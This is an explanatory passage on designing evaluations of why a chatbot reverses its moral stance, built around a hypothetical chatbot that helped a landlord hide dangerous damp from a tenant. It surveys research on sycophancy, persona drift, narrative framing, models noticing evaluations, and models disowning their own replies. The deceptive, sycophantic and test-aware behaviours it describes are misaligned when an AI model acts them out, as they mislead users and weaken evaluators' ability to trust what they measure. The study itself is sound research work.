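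Base models can be sycophantic too. On factual questions, the three base models dropped a correct answer under pressure more often than their fine-tuned versions did, although base models also produce more malformed replies, which makes them harder to score. If a base model continues the landlord's transcript with an apology, that is evidence against a return to default, but the model may still be echoing her guilt. The study also doesn't fully rule out preference training as a cause of sycophancy because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, much of the example data came from larger models that had gone through preference training.

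### Comparing the change with the evidence

A change of mind is not sycophantic if the user has supplied a good reason for it. To separate the two, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, compare a model's revised belief with the one that its own earlier estimates imply. They ask the model how likely a claim $X$ is, how likely some evidence $E$ would be if $X$ were true, and how likely it would be if $X$ were false. Bayes' rule then gives the belief the model ought to reach:

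$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \neg X)\,(1 - P(X))}.$$

They compare this with the model's answers to three versions of the question. The first gives only the evidence, the second adds that a named person believes $X$, and the third adds that the user believes it. The difference between the last two answers measures the extra weight the model gives to an opinion because it is the user's.

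In the landlord's case, let $X$ be the claim that the message blaming condensation was seriously wrong, and let $E$ be the news from the hospital. Suppose that, before the news, a fresh copy of the model gives $X$ a probability of 30%. It considers the news 20% likely if $X$ is true and 5% likely if it is false. The belief it ought to reach is

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.30}{0.20 \times 0.30 + 0.05 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.060}{0.095} \approx 63\%.$$

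The evaluator then asks for the model's actual belief in the three versions, and gets these invented answers:

| Version of the question | Model's answer | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| The news only | 65% | 1.9 to 1 |
| The news, and a neighbour thinks it was seriously wrong | 68% | 2.1 to 1 |
| The news, and the landlord thinks it was seriously wrong | 85% | 5.7 to 1 |

With the news alone, the model moves about as far as it should. The neighbour's opinion adds little, but the landlord's multiplies the odds by a further 2.7. This model both responds to the reason and agrees with the user. Comparing only 30% with 85% would not have separated the two effects.

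Real models differ widely in how much their answers change when an opinion is the user's own. In tests by Atwell and colleagues, attributing an opinion to the user rather than to someone else multiplied the odds by about 1.08 for GPT-4o mini and by 3.2 for the smallest Llama model. Most of GPT-4o mini's shift came from being told that anyone held the view. Atwell and colleagues point out that the method may understate sycophancy, because a user who mentions only one outside opinion may seem to share it.

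Sycophancy can also improve the answer by accident. If the model had moved only from 30% to 45% after the news, the landlord's guilt might have brought it close to the correct 63%. Atwell and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly in models that updated too little. So a revision of the right size doesn't prove that the reasons caused it.

The method also needs many cases, because the models' answers typically missed the Bayesian figure by 20 to 45 percentage points even when the question contained no opinion. The gap between 85% and 63% in the landlord's example is no bigger than that ordinary error, so it would count as evidence only if it appeared across dozens of similar cases.

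*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tracks a model's beliefs over a whole conversation. When the correct answer can be calculated, it compares the model's estimate with that answer at every turn. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads three times in four flips, the correct estimate of the chance of heads is $(1+3)/(2+4)$, or 67%. Larger models' estimates moved in the right direction but often went too far, giving probabilities near 0 or 1 when the evidence was still moderate.

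No such formula exists for their moral task, which uses 100 posts from r/AmItheAsshole. They divided each post into segments and gave these to the model either as a plain sequence of facts or as messages from a simulated poster whom the model was advising. Models advising the poster were less inclined to find the poster at fault. This bias was strongest early on, and the larger models reduced it as more facts came in. The poster's tone, whether apologetic or defensive, had little effect on the final verdict but did affect the replies. On 6% to 20% of apologetic turns, the models argued against blame that the poster had rightly accepted.

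An evaluator can use the same comparison by giving a fresh copy of the model the facts from messages 1 to 39 as a neutral report and asking it to judge the chatbot's conduct at several points. If the copy already objects to the listing at message 6, the relevant reason was available to the model all along, and the long delay needs another explanation, such as a bias towards the person the chatbot was helping.

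### Moral judgments without a right answer

The Bayesian method checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent, and Atwell and colleagues stress that consistent beliefs aren't necessarily morally correct. A model that started out nearly certain that landlords may hide anything they like could follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still end up with a terrible view. Samanta and colleagues use the most popular Reddit verdict as their standard, which comes from outside the model but can also be wrong.

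It is also unclear what the hospital news is evidence of. The chatbot knew about the damp when it blamed condensation, and on many moral views, whether that was wrong depends on what it knew then, not on who later became ill. If so, the news should make the harm seem greater but barely change the verdict on the conduct. On other views, the outcome is part of what makes the act wrong. The evaluator can avoid some of this dispute by asking separately how dangerous the damp was and whether it is wrong to hide a danger of that size. The news bears directly on the first question, which is factual, but gives the model little reason to change its answer to the second, which is moral. If the moral answer changes sharply along with the factual one, something other than the evidence is probably the cause.

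Finally, the Bayesian comparison can show that some change was warranted, but not how much remorse the model should express. A model could raise its estimate from 30% to 63% and write either a calm correction or a tearful vow.

### Return to the default assistant

Models are not very good at playing bad people. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked 18 model versions to play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. An AI rater deducted points whenever a performance departed from the character's description.

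| Type of character | Average fidelity score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Most of the decline comes between flawed characters and selfish ones, well before outright villainy. Among villains, the models lost the most points on hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness. They often replaced scheming with plain aggression. In a scene between two manipulative rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match where the novel has an attempted seduction. Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which seems plausible, though they didn't compare the models with versions that lacked it. The paragons, which models play best, include at least one redeemed sinner, the ex-convict Jean Valjean of *Les Misérables*.

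The landlord's chatbot had a difficult kind of role. It had to deceive a tenant politely over many messages for someone else's profit, though it didn't have to be cruel. If such a role is hard to sustain, the chatbot might slip out of it.

Research on long role-plays suggests that models do drift out of character, usually towards their default behaviour. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models became less faithful to their assigned characters as the dialogue went on, and their answers to unsafe requests became safer, approaching those of the same models with no character. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed personas for 100 turns. Sarcastic personas became less hostile, especially in DeepSeek and GPT, and cold ones became warmer in all three models tested. A common explanation, summarised in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that the instruction setting up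 the character influences the model less as other text accumulates.

That explanation doesn't quite fit the landlord's chat. The chatbot took on the role of accomplice through its own replies, so there was no instruction to fade, and every new message added to the evidence for the role. A gradual return to default also wouldn't explain why the change was sudden.

However, the default assistant could also return suddenly. The words "hospital" and "breathing trouble" resemble the medical and safety questions on which post-training has given it firm habits, so they could bring it back within a single reply. The context would then contain a series of harmful messages in the assistant's own name. Because its training favours honesty and avoiding harm, it would naturally admit what the messages did, apologise and promise not to do it again. That would look exactly like repentance, although the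 model had learned nothing and the character apologising had never really been the accomplice. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes a similar separation, in which a conversation still represents an assigned persona while the default assistant speaks in the first person.

If the default assistant has returned, its usual caution should apply to every subject, not only damp. It should also decline to help the landlord overstate her income on a mortgage form, whereas a character in a redemption plot has repented of one particular wrong and might still help. The return could also happen without a dramatic event. Earlier replies lose much of their influence when the topic changes, so a few questions about recipes followed by a plain request to hide damp might be enough to get a refusal, even with no sick child or remorse in the conversation.

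### Signs in a transcript

Message 40 is too sudden for drift. With a child in hospital, a default assistant would normally give practical advice, such as telling the doctor about the damp and warning the tenant, and a chatbot responding to reasons would have the same grounds for doing so. The landlord's chatbot gave no such advice and wrote about itself. These features favour story completion or agreement with the user, but only slightly, because a rerun might have included the advice.

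| Explanation | Sign in favour | Sign against |
|---|---|---|
| Story completion | Remorse comes at the dramatic high point and reads like a confession, with little practical help | The same remorse appears in a dull chat containing the same facts |
| Drift | Tone and stance change a little at a time, before any bad news | The chatbot reverses itself in one message |
| Agreement with the user | The verdict follows the user's feelings, or the reply excuses the user | The chatbot keeps its new view when the user objects without giving a reason |
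| Return to default | The usual caution and practical advice come back on every subject at once | The chatbot still helps with an unrelated deception |
| Response to reasons | The reply identifies the fact that changed its assessment, changes by a suitable amount, and tries to limit the harm | The chatbot still blames itself for the illness after the doctor traces it to a virus |

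## Changing the story while keeping the reasons fixed

In the landlord's chat, the drama, the new facts and her guilt all appear in message 39, so the evaluator can't tell from the transcript alone which of them produced the apology. To separate their effects, the evaluator can rewrite the chat, changing how the events are told but keeping the facts about the damp the same, and count the turnarounds in each version. In 2026 several groups made this kind of change to moral questions, but not to chats in which the chatbot itself had done wrong.

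### Grim stories before a moral test

In *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026), Yu, Ma and colleagues gave ten models unpleasant stories and then a standard test of moral judgment, the Moral Scenarios part of the MMLU benchmark. They wrote 100 stories about homicides, adapted from real cases, and 200 about everyday deception, violence, invasions of privacy and mistreatment of vulnerable people. Average accuracy fell by 12% to 31%. After the homicide stories, GPT-4.1 mini dropped from 60% to 49% and Mistral 7B from 53% to 39%, while Nemotron 49B hardly changed. Errors increased most on ambiguous questions and on those about vulnerable people.

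The baseline was the same test with no story. The drop could therefore come from the grimness of the stories or from putting a lot of unrelated text in front of the questions. Stories of the same length about a neutral subject, such as allotments, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

In another, better-controlled comparison, they told the same events in the first person ("I committed...") and in the third. The first-person stories did more damage, by up to 18% in some settings. Both versions contain the same grim story, so the point of view itself made a difference for at least some models.

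A model can lose accuracy by becoming too strict as well as too lenient. The GPT models and DeepSeek V3.2 became more tolerant of mild wrongs, but Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B started condemning harmless behaviour. In the landlord's chat, if grim material had made the model stricter about everything, it might condemn its own listing without having weighed the facts about the damp, and this could be mistaken for a moral turnaround.

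### The same conflict told another way

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had four models judge 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, then judge them again after edits. When the posts were repeated unedited, the models gave inconsistent verdicts in 4% to 13% of cases. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range. Edits they call point-of-view changes altered 24.3%.

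That label is a little misleading. One of the two changes turned the post into a third-person narrative, which altered 27.3% of verdicts. The other kept the first person but removed the forum's vocabulary, and still altered 21.3%. Since this second version kept the same narrator, much of the effect may come from how the model classified the text. However, the researchers also adapted their instructions to each format, and instructions alone had a large effect. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt altered 22.5% of verdicts. When the researchers removed the instructions and let the models reply freely, the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%.

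Given the last result, asking the model to choose between "the chatbot did wrong" and "the chatbot did nothing wrong" could produce much more blame than its ordinary replies contain. To measure a turnaround, the evaluator should therefore let the model write message 40 freely and classify the reply afterwards.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed facts in the story as well as how it was told. They gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule might do some good, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, added vivid suffering such as "terrified screams", or replaced the strangers with the model's family. They sampled each scenario 60 times, with different wordings and answer orders. Most shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. Models that firmly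 followed the rules in the plain version shifted about as much as the others, so a model that behaves well in a plain test may still be swayed by a story.

In a survey of 132 people, the family version had the largest effect, at 12 points, whereas the models on average responded most to the stated benefits. Family ties are a moral reason on many views, and benefits are one on nearly all, so only the version with vivid suffering comes close to changing the story alone, and even screams are some evidence of how badly people are hurt. Sauter and Schirmer also acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant edits as a control, so it is unclear how much any rewording would have shifted the answers.

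Other results suggest that vivid writing does little by itself. *Framing Matters* (2026) tested three small open models and found that vivid narration had about as much effect as a paraphrase, while wording that favoured particular values had a much larger effect. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that adding a fixed emotional opening to a prompt usually changed accuracy only slightly.

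The best-controlled of these experiments found almost no effect. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) had eight models make decisions under written rules, such as whether to approve a mortgage for an applicant whose credit score is 672 when the minimum is 680. They added either a harrowing account of housing insecurity or a passage of nearly the same length about an unrelated subject, such as a botanical garden. To check that the models could change their decisions at all, they also raised the score to 700. Models responded correctly to changes of evidence in 82% of cases. The effect of the hardship stories was 0.003 on Cohen's *h*, a measure of the gap between two proportions. At an approval rate of about 50%, that is less than a fifth of a percentage point. Comparable studies of people find *h* values of 0.3 to 0.8. The effect stayed negligible when Chun and Elkins removed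 the instruction to ignore such stories.

A mortgage rule leaves no room for sympathy, but the landlord's chatbot had no rule about damp. It is more like the models judging forum posts, so the story probably has some effect on it. The evaluator could test whether a rule removes that effect by adding a standing instruction that listings must disclose known defects, but the chatbot might then refuse at message 5, and there would be no turnaround to study.

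### Reasons and pressure in the same experiment

*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the landlord's situation by varying reasons and irrelevant pressures within a conversation. A simulated user described a dilemma, gave one point for an action and one against, and asked four frontier models for advice. The researchers varied the order of the two points, whether they came in one message or two, whether the user stated a view, and whether something new came up later. Combining these variations with 200 dilemmas gave 48,000 conversations.

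A relevant new consideration shifted the final advice by up to 0.66 on average, on a scale from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do). Neither talk about the weather nor putting the new message in capital letters had any effect. The user's stated view shifted the advice by as much as 6.5% of the scale on average in the Gemini and GPT models, but had no significant effect on Claude Opus 4.6. These models could distinguish reasons from small talk, but small talk has no plot, so the experiment doesn't show whether a dramatic turn in the story would change their advice without a new reason.

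Reversing the order of the two points switched the advice between for and against the action in 13% to 22% of cases. The later point tended to have more influence, mainly when the two came in separate messages. Unlike van Nuenen and Sachdeva, the researchers ran each conversation only once, so some of these reversals may be noise. But the greater influence of the later point complicates the prediction that remorse should come late in a redemption plot. News from the hospital could affect the advice more in message 39 than in message 7 just because it came last.

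Tennant and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their conversations had at most five turns, and their new considerations often mixed facts with moral points. The models were also advising someone else, so they had no misconduct of their own to regret.

### Four versions of the landlord's chat

The idea that story arcs affect chatbots in long conversations is still mostly a hypothesis. *The Storyteller in the Model* (Rigby, Saremi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature and concludes that the evidence is consistent with the idea, but they ran no test. The result they consider most direct is that a prompt containing many examples of forbidden behaviour weakens a model's safety training, but a list of examples can do that without any plot. They also acknowledge that post-training could account for the behaviour they attribute to narrative.

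A direct test would replay the landlord's chat in four versions, varying whether it includes a new reason and whether it has dramatic framing. None of the experiments above applied such a design to a chatbot's own wrongdoing.

In the dramatic versions, the tenant cries when she gets the keys and sends a thank-you card, and message 39 builds up to the news. The plain versions replace those details with equally long remarks about keys and paint, and message 39 is a set of notes. The landlord is brisk in all four versions, so that sycophancy isn't mistaken for an effect of the story. The hospital also appears in all four.

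| Message 39 | Dramatic framing | Plain framing |
|---|---|---|
| New reason | The tenant rang at midnight from the hospital. Her little girl couldn't get her breath, and the doctor asked about mould. | Tenant's child in hospital Tues. Breathing trouble. Dr asked re mould. |
| No new reason | The tenant rang at midnight from the hospital. Her little girl had broken her wrist, and the doctor asked about the swings. | Tenant's child in hospital Tues. Broken wrist. Dr asked re swings. |

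The evaluator can avoid adding a new reason but can't remove the old one. The damp has been part of the conversation since message 5, and removing it would also remove the wrong that the chatbot is supposed to regret. A turnaround in the bottom row might therefore be a late response to the damp.

Suppose the evaluator runs each version 200 times and counts the turnarounds. These rates are invented:

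| | Dramatic framing | Plain framing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reason | 70% | 25% | 45 points |
| No new reason | 55% | 10% | 45 points |
| Difference | 15 points | 15 points | |

The story effect is the average difference between dramatic and plain framing, and the reasons effect is the average difference between having and not having a new reason:

$$\text{story effect} = \frac{(70-25)+(55-10)}{2} = 45,$$

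$$\text{reasons effect} = \frac{(70-55)+(25-10)}{2} = 15.$$

A rate $p$ estimated from $n$ runs has variance $p(1-p)/n$. Both effects are half of a sum and difference of the same four rates, so they have the same standard error:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30+0.55\times0.45+0.25\times0.75+0.10\times0.90}{200}} \approx 0.03.$$

That is 3 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 39 to 51 points for the story effect and from 9 to 21 for the reasons effect. Both effects would be real in this example, but the story effect would be about three times as large. If neither the drama nor the new reason ever prevents an apology, then of every 70 turnarounds in the version with both, 45 would not have happened without the drama and 15 would not have happened without the new reason.

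Some of the 15 points may not be a response to reasons, because breathing trouble and mould are mentioned only in the top row and could prompt the model to return to its default assistant behaviour.

These intervals also apply to only one chat. To generalise to others, the evaluator needs more stories, such as the car dealer's and the caterer's. If the 200 runs per version came from 20 stories with ten replies each, and replies to the same story had a correlation of 0.3, they would provide only as much information as about 54 independent runs. The standard error would nearly double, and the interval for the reasons effect would run from about 4 to 26 points. Using the same 20 stories in all four versions would recover some of the precision, because the evaluator could compare versions of the same story.

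It also helps to decide beforehand how large an effect has to be to matter. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), which studied a different kind of framing (describing outcomes as lives saved or lives lost), set a threshold of 10 points in its written analysis plan before the results came in. With the same threshold here, a story effect of 4 points would count as too small to explain message 40, even if a large enough experiment could distinguish it from zero.

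### When the story and the reasons interact

In the example, the drama adds 45 points with or without a new reason. The interaction, which is how much the drama's effect changes when there is a new reason, is therefore 45 − 45 = 0. Its standard error is 6 points, twice that of the main effects, so an interaction of 10 points in either direction could easily go unnoticed.

Large interactions would change the interpretation completely. Each row below gives invented percentages for the four versions, followed by the effects in points.

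| Pattern | Both | Story only | Reasons only | Neither | Story effect | Reasons effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | 70 | 55 | 25 | 10 | 45 | 15 | 0 |
| Each needs the other | 70 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 30 | +40 |
| Either is enough | 70 | 65 | 65 | 10 | 30 | 30 | −50 |

The second and third patterns have identical main effects but describe very different models. In the second, the news about mould does little unless it comes as part of a story. The drama might draw the model's attention to a fact it would otherwise miss, or a confession might fit the plot only if the damp has caused a real injury. In the third, either the drama or the reason alone produces turnarounds almost as often as both together. Removing only the drama would then lower the rate from 70% to 65%, even though the drama has a large effect by itself.

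The choice of scale also affects whether the analysis finds an interaction. In the first pattern, the new reason adds 15 percentage points with or without the drama, so there is no interaction on that scale. But it triples the odds of a turnaround in the plain version (from 1:9 to 1:3) and less than doubles them in the dramatic one, so a program that works in odds would estimate a negative interaction. The evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the results.

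### Five sharper tests

Comparing the four versions measures how much the story matters, but some of the explanations remain hard to tell apart. More specific changes to the chat can test those explanations against one another.

| Change to the chat | Story completion | Agreement with the landlord | Return to default | Response to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad argument at the climax | Full apology | Apology only if she accepts the argument | Apology only if the topic brings back its caution | Rejects the argument |
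| Good argument at a dull moment | Little remorse | Carries on while she seems unconcerned | Objects if the topic brings back its caution | Objects straight away |
| Same facts as a plain log | Much less remorse | No change if her view is the same | Same caution | Same judgment |
| Plot of corruption | Suggests a cover-up | No cover-up unless she wants one | Advises honesty | Advises honesty |
| Cut before the ending | Some early confessions | No confession | No more confessions than in a dull chat | No more confessions than in a dull chat |

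In the bad-argument version, message 39 still includes the midnight phone call, but the child has a broken wrist, and the tenant's mother blames the flat because a bird flew into it on the day they moved in. The landlord passes this on without comment. A chatbot that responds to reasons might still regret the listing, but not because of the bird. If the chatbot being tested apologises as often as it did over the mould, and accepts that its listing brought the family bad luck, the quality of the argument made no difference.

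In a related experiment with no story, Kim and Flanigan (2026, *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*) told nine models that experts or most people favoured one answer, but gave no argument for it. On factual questions, the models were on average 1.58 times as likely to abandon a wrong answer for a right one as the reverse. On moral questions the ratio was 1.04, so they switched about equally often in either direction. But on two-option moral questions, their original answers matched the benchmark only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A model that doesn't track the benchmark's idea of right and wrong can't be expected to yield more readily to pressure towards the benchmark's answers. The experiment shows that endorsement without reasons can change moral answers, but it is weak evidence that models can't recognise a good moral argument.

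The good argument could come in message 11, between questions about bins and the deposit. The landlord mentions that a surveyor found mould behind the plaster and called the room unsafe for a small child, then asks when the recycling goes out. A chatbot that responds to reasons should object before answering about the recycling. Given Tennant and colleagues' finding about order, though, a model might neglect the surveyor's finding just because the question about bins comes later. The evaluator should therefore also run a version in which the surveyor's finding comes at the end of the message. If only position matters, the model should object in this version, even though the chat is just as dull.

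A plain log would reduce each of the landlord's messages to dated notes without changing the events or their order. The nearest experiment, van Nuenen and Sachdeva's third-person retelling, also changed the format and the instructions, so the landlord's log should stay in chat form. A chatbot may also write a shorter apology just because the user's messages are shorter, so the evaluator should record whether the reply admits the wrong and changes course separately from how much remorse it expresses.

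The corruption plot reverses the original. For 38 messages the chatbot is scrupulous. Its honest listing puts off one viewer after another, the landlord falls behind on the mortgage, and a neighbour who lied about the damp in his own flat lets it in a day. A tenant finally moves in, knowing about the damp but not how bad it is. Then the child goes into hospital and the doctor asks about mould, as before, and the landlord asks what happens now. This is the point in the plot where an honest adviser gives in. It is a harder test of story completion than a chat in which the chatbot had helped the landlord deceive people from the start, because the chatbot's earlier replies were honest, so habit can't be the reason if it now suggests denying everything.

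There is weak evidence that stories can have this effect. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a model that had read about people cheated in divorces stopped recommending a fair division of property and instead suggested ways to move assets out of reach first. This is a single example, chosen to illustrate the problem, and nobody has yet tried the landlord's version.

The last change is to stop the original chat after message 38, before the news, and have the landlord ask, "Anything else I should be thinking about?" A model completing a redemption plot may confess early, especially if people who have read only that far already expect it to. An open question also invites caution from any model, so the evaluator should compare the response with one to the same question at the end of an equally long, dull chat with the same misconduct. This test, also only a proposal, would be most informative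 alongside the corruption plot, where a model that anticipates the ending should start making excuses instead.

### Edits that change the reasons

A story is hard to change without also changing the reasons in it. The child's drawing on the thank-you card adds drama, but the chatbot also learns from it that a child will be living in a damp flat. If the plain version leaves the child out until message 39, the "story effect" will include the chatbot's response to that fact. The plain version therefore needs to mention early on that one of the occupants is four years old.

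Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people check 100 of their edited posts. Both judged that every post had kept its central conflict, and 94% of the posts passed all the checks, including those for unintended changes and natural wording. The evaluator can run the same checks and add a stricter one by asking people who have seen only one version to list everything that makes the flat more or less dangerous. If people list more for the dramatic version, that version needs more editing.

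A null result needs checking too. Chun and Elkins could trust theirs because the same models did change their decisions when the credit score changed. For the landlord's chatbot, the equivalent check is a version where the surveyor finds that the wall is dry and the mark is an old tea stain. If the model still vows never to hide a hazard again, it isn't responding to the facts, and we can learn little about reasons from its apologies in the other versions.

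### Replies the model did not write

If the landlord mentions a thank-you card in message 21, the chatbot's next reply has to fit. The evaluator can write that reply or let the model generate it. Generated replies are the model's own, but they will differ between versions in more than the intended details, and in some runs the chatbot may refuse to keep hiding the damp. Replies the evaluator writes can stay almost identical between versions, but the model may not treat them as its own.

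Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, show how serious that could be. They found questions on which a model consistently preferred one option, such as indie games over blockbusters. They then inserted an earlier reply in which the model seemed to have chosen the opposite, and asked for a final answer. In 28% of these trials, Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned the inserted choice but, when asked afterwards, didn't identify the reply as not its own. In the landlord's chat, such a reversal would look like a turnaround, even though the model was giving the answer it would have given all along. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) also reports that post-trained models recognise and react to text they generated themselves.

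Asking the model whether it wrote the earlier replies does not reliably show whether it did. Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing inserted replies in 88% of transcripts that showed serious misconduct, but Wang and colleagues had no genuine transcripts of that kind for comparison. In ordinary coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 also denied writing most of its own successful work.

It is safer to run the experiment with both generated and written replies. With generated replies, the evaluator keeps only the runs in which the chatbot went along with the concealment and reports their number for each version. With written replies, the evaluator adds a control that ends with a routine request. If the chatbot often confesses even then, the scripted misconduct is producing turnarounds without the story or the new reason.

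### Models that notice the test

Models can sometimes recognise an evaluation, and they may then behave better than usual. This could inflate the story effect, because a midnight phone call about a sick child in a flat with concealed damp looks much like a scenario invented to test a chatbot's morals, while notes about bins and paint look more like a real landlord's. The model might therefore apologise more in the dramatic versions because they contain signs of a test, not because it is completing a redemption plot.

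After the model has written message 40, the evaluator can ask it whether the conversation seemed like a test and compare the answers across the four versions. A model may not report this accurately, so the writing should also be realistic. For example, a real landlord would probably interrupt her bad news to complain about the letting agent, misspell the street name, and never mention the card again.

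### Judges who are moved by the story

The drama may also influence the people coding the replies. A sentence such as "I should have told you to warn her" can seem like deep remorse after the midnight phone call but like ordinary advice after a set of notes. Coders who see the whole chat may therefore find more turnarounds in the dramatic versions even when the replies are the same.

Language models used as coders have related problems. *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation* (Farzi, Dietz and Carton) tested whether relabelling one speaker in an online argument as "Me" would bias a model's view of who attacked whom and who was to blame. Only the label changed, so any shift in the verdict would come from it. The coding model could make the same error with the landlord's transcript if it reads her messages as its own user's.

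Coders should therefore see only message 40 from each transcript, in random order and with the hospital details replaced by neutral words. To check that this is enough, the evaluator can put the same reply in a dramatic and a plain transcript and send them to different coders. If the reply scores higher in the dramatic transcript, the coders are adding to the story effect.

### Changing the model instead of the text

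All of these problems come from editing or reading the text. In principle, the evaluator could leave the chat unchanged and reduce the model's sensitivity to stories instead. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for components inside three small models whose activity rises with how story-like a text is. Disabling those components made the models disproportionately worse at predicting story-like text and made their own writing less story-like. Similarly, Sauter and Schirmer adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B to raise or lower its sensitivity to emotional and other details in moral dilemmas, which reduced its scores on general benchmarks by 1 to 3 points.

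Nobody has used either method on a moral turnaround. It would be good evidence for story completion if disabling the narrative components reduced the rate of apologies in the original chat from 70% to nearly 25%, the plain version's rate, while the model still objected to the surveyor's report in message 11. If apologies and objections both fell, disabling the components could just have made the model worse at following a long conversation. Liu and colleagues' benchmark results were mixed, so the evaluator would have to check for that damage before interpreting the drop in apologies.

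## Checking whether the change reaches later conduct

The evaluator can continue the chat past message 40 to see how the landlord's chatbot acts after its apology, because knowing why it apologised would not reveal this. Using copies of the chat, the evaluator can try several continuations without one affecting another.

*ContextEcho* does this with coding sessions. It copies everything the model can see at a given point, asks one question in the copy, and then discards the copy. If the landlord instead asked for a second listing and then a car advert in the same chat, a refusal of the listing would still be in the context and might itself lead the chatbot to refuse the advert.

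### Five tests, from near to far

The evaluator needs three kinds of copy. The before-news copies stop at message 38. The practical copies include the news from the hospital, followed by a reply about treating the wall and telling the doctor. The apology copies include the news and the original message 40. Without the practical copies, the evaluator might credit the apology with caution that came from the news alone.

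| Test | What the landlord asks for | If the chatbot acts honestly | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar request | A listing for her other damp flat, after a few messages about parking | The change outlasts message 40, at least on this subject | The vow fails within the same chat |
| Unlike request with the same moral structure | An advert for her car that hides its bad brakes | The change covers dangers outside the home | The change covers little more than damp |
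| Task with tools | A completed letting form, based on files that include a survey | The change affects work in which nobody discusses morals | The change affects conversation more than conduct |
| Summarised chat | The second listing, after software has replaced the messages with a summary | The change doesn't need the original scene | The change depended on something the summary left out |
| Fresh chat | Any of these, with no history | The model would have acted well without the turnaround | The vow is false for other users |

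If the chatbot refuses a similar request later, that is weak evidence of a real change, because a chatbot playing a reformed character would also refuse, and its vow is still in the context. If it complies, the result is more informative, because it shows that the vow didn't hold even while it was in the context. The evaluator can measure the vow's effect by deleting it from some copies of the conversation and leaving the admission and the remorse.

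In the unlike request, the landlord says she is selling her car, whose brakes grind, and asks for an advert that won't put buyers off. As with the damp, she wants to hide a physical danger from someone who can't easily see it. But the vow mentions only hazards "in a home", so a chatbot merely following the vow's wording would write the advert. A refusal could still reflect general timidity, so in another set of copies the landlord asks for a flattering advert for a car with sound brakes and an ugly colour. A chatbot that refuses this too has become more cautious but not more honest.

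Suppose the evaluator runs each test in 200 copies of each kind and gets these invented rates of honest conduct:

| Test | Before-news copies | Practical copies | Apology copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second damp flat | 10% | 55% | 90% |
| Car with bad brakes | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| Letting form | 30% | 45% | 45% |
| Second flat, after a summary | 10% | 50% | 55% |

The apology adds 35 points for the second flat and 30 for the car, but nothing for the form. After a summary, only 5 of the 35 points remain.

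A fresh chat contains none of these messages, so it needs only one refusal rate. Suppose the model refuses to write the damp listing in 65% of fresh chats. The landlord's chat had then lowered the rate to 10%, and the rate in the apology copies is 90%. If the model had simply returned to its default, that rate would be near 65%. The other 25 points could come from the apology or from the news, which might make even the default assistant more careful. The evaluator can test this by telling a fresh copy about the child before making the request.

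### What a model says and what it does

The letting form matters because a chatbot can state its principles and still fill in a form dishonestly. Suppose the chatbot can open the landlord's files and submit documents for her, and she asks it to register the second flat before five o'clock. The folder includes a survey that found mould behind the plaster, and the form has a box for known defects. The evaluator looks at what the chatbot puts in the box and checks whether it opened the survey, because a chatbot that left out the mould without reading the survey was careless rather than deceptive.

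Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) also measured statements and actions separately in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked models for their position on moral dilemmas, safety queries and political questions, and gave them matching tasks in which each choice of tool implied a position. For example, a model asked about banning single-use plastics also had to choose between plastic and reusable utensils. The models then debated another model, faced ten rounds of persuasion, read long texts or did research online. Afterwards, the researchers repeated the questions and tasks and counted how often the position had changed.

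| Model | Statement changed after debate | Action changed after debate | Statement changed after reading | Action changed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |

After debates, GPT-5 changed its statements more often than its actions, while Claude did the opposite. Geng and colleagues describe the two measures as partially misaligned, although they write in their abstract that changes in behaviour align with changes in stated beliefs. GPT-5 changed its statement in about 55 of 100 cases and its action in about 41, but these averages don't show how often both changed in the same case. The overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 41 cases, and would be about 22 if the two changes were unrelated. An evaluator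 should therefore record both measures for every copy, and count the copies in which the chatbot condemns concealment and then leaves the defects box empty.

The rates also include any inconsistency the models would have shown if asked twice with nothing in between. This could account for much of a rate near 7%, but it hardly matters for a rate of 55%.

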